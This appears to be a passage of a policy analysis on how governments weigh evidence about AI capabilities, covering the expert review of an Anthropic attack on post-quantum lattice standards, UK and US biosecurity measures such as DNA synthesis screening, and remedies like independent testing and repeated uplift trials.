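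A panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its assessment the same day. It found that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard and recommended that organisations keep switching to them. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the standards, reaffirmed its confidence in them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

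An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice because its advantage appears only on enormous problems. Suppose an old method takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 1,000,000 × n². The new method is faster once n exceeds a million, but at n = 1,000 it is a thousand times slower. Similarly, at the sizes in use today, Anthropic's attack would take far more computing than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be enough, according to a panel member interviewed in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

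That panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, so he has a stake in their reputation. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Anthropic reached the same conclusion, even though Anthropic would have had a far more dramatic announcement if the standards had been broken. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that researchers at the internet company Cloudflare also found that the attack would need hardware far beyond anything that exists.

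Several cryptographers had two weeks, rather than a day, to work on the assessment, because Anthropic had privately shared its findings with them on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. In July the designers of HAWK, a candidate for a future standard, withdrew it 17 hours after Anthropic published an attack on it, but they had been studying the attack for weeks, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. When the researcher Yilei Chen claimed in 2024 to have found a quantum attack on lattices, experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). Governments that want a same-day answer therefore need experts who have seen the work in advance.

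Hints about the private review leaked, and for several days people speculated that AI had broken the encryption behind banking and cryptocurrencies. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). Two members of Congress requested a classified briefing hours before the papers came out. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, criticises the commentators as well for not waiting for the details.

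If agencies had believed the rumours and stopped moving to the new standards, they would probably have kept using older systems that a quantum computer could break with far less effort. The accurate judgement left policy mostly unchanged, but it strengthened the case for systems in which organisations can easily replace one algorithm with another, because the panel expects researchers to improve the attack and Anthropic says its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice has fallen.

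The method will be hard to apply to biology. Cryptographers could read the papers and calculate what the attack would cost, but nobody can use a model's VCT score to calculate how many novices would succeed in a lab. Even the best panel of virologists would have to wait for a trial or make an estimate.

Outsiders cannot always check claims about AI capabilities, even in cryptography. On 2 December three US security agencies announced that recent discoveries by AI companies had implications for encryption in use today, though the agencies saw no immediate or widespread threat. The lattice papers do not affect that encryption, so the agencies seem to have had other, unpublished discoveries in mind.

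### What evidence governments cite in biology

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It committed £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credit for using their models. The government justified the lab by saying that AI creates new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity" (reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*). It cited no test or trial to support this.

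The government had evidence of its own. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, the institute reported in December 2025 that AI was enabling people without expertise to do laboratory tasks they could not have managed before. The Active Site trial does not support a claim that strong, because novices in the trial did about as well on the core tasks without AI. The institute's study of written protocols, in which models greatly improved non-experts' plans, better supports the government's more cautious "could".

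If officials did overestimate how much AI helps novices, the mistake probably made little difference to their decision to back the lab, because faster vaccines and earlier warnings are also useful against natural outbreaks. The government had economic and diplomatic reasons too. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the lab as part of Britain's effort to stay relevant in AI as an "honest broker" while it lags behind the United States and China in building models. Lobbying may also have influenced the decision, since the two companies will supply up to two-thirds of the initial resources, and Anthropic's head of international affairs, Matt Clifford, used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI.

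The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts wrote to inform governments, is more careful to distinguish a model's accuracy from the help it gives people. But part of its evidence on biology is that developers added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, which shows what they feared rather than what novices can do. If a government cites the report, and a company then cites the government's concern, the same uncertainty may look like three independent findings. The evidence on cybersecurity has become more direct. According to Fox in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition discussed AI attacks largely as hypothetical, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents.

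US officials have concentrated on laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than on AI models. A White House policy from July 2026 restricts certain dangerous experiments, including some that make organisms designed on a computer. It does not restrict purely computational work unless a "country of concern" or similar party is involved. A second policy, from 5 November, requires scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order.

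One claim behind the second policy, that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening would miss, is fairly well supported. NIST has warned of this, and the National Academies' committee had already found that design tools could produce toxins that evade screening. In ABC-Bench, general AI agents also beat most of the biologists at a similar task.

The argument for screening DNA orders is older than these AI tools, however. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that people can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, which reports on an open letter from June 2026. In the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require every supplier to screen orders. They wrote only of a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. Two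 DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the letter, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Companies that already screen orders have a commercial reason to want the same rules for their competitors.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum for screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. Officials can act on any of these without knowing accurately what the latest model can do. Most Americans also want the government involved in regulating AI, which gives politicians a reason to act regardless of benchmark results.

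Delay explains the timing better than any misjudgement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the screening rules within 90 days and the research policy within 120. The research policy arrived about ten months late and the screening policy fifteen months late. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that guidance promised for an earlier screening standard had still not appeared by 2 October, eleven days before the standard was due to take effect. The screening policy, issued in November, applies only to federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with an existing bill, which senators from both parties introduced in February, four months before the open letter.

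The Congressional Research Service's briefing has given members of Congress little measured evidence. The July version quotes Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing, saying she did not see chatbots "coming up with a brand-new idea". The November version drops the quotation. Neither version mentions the VCT, the Active Site trial or any other benchmark or uplift study.

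Doudna's remark is about originality, and the evidence on that in biology is still mixed. Copying a known weapon does not require a new idea, so the remark is not reassurance about safety, though a reader could easily take it that way. A legislator who read the July briefing would have learned that a famous scientist was unimpressed and that some companies were worried, but could not have told which view was closer to the truth.

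### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Independent testing has the best record. The AI Security Institute confirmed within a week that Mythos Preview was a real advance, and identified an important question that it could not answer with its tests. Such testing depends on money and access. News Times reports that the British institute has had £360 million in government funding, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure covers several years, but the gap is still large. In October the UK promised its institute another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

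Testers also need to see what companies leave out of their public reports. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and describes its review as the first of its kind. Anthropic could have refused, as any developer can where no law requires it to cooperate. A government could reduce the doubts about METR's independence by choosing and paying the reviewers itself.

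Repeated trials would fill the largest gap in biology, and they are cheap by government standards. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so the £100 million that Britain has committed to its new lab would pay for about 70 like it. With a trial every six months, as METR suggests, officials would see whether novices are getting more help as models improve. There is some evidence that such results change informed people's minds. After the first trial, about two in five of the forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates of the risk.

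Domain scientists can help officials only if they have access to the models or results in question. The cryptographers did well because they knew the subject and had the papers two weeks early. The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team combines similar knowledge, with virologists and bacteriologists working beside machine learning researchers, according to one of its job advertisements (AI Security Institute (2026)). The National Academies' report shows the risk of asking experts only once. A standing panel with access to unreleased models could have issued a one-page update on the day the phage results appeared.

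Briefings and demonstrations are the easiest remedy to arrange, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions on AI. Research on other subjects suggests that they can work. In Brazil, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) told randomly chosen mayors about studies showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their towns about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Reminder letters are cheap and hardly anyone objects to them, so information may have less influence on a question that divides parties and affects large companies.

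A demonstration can also mislead, because people tend to read too much into a single success or failure. A better briefing would show several attempts, including failures, and give the results for people working without AI. Researchers could test such a briefing by giving it to a random half of a group of legislative staff, then asking the whole group to predict a model's scores on new tasks and to choose between several policies. If the briefing improved the predictions but did not affect the choices, correcting officials' beliefs about AI would probably do little to change their decisions.
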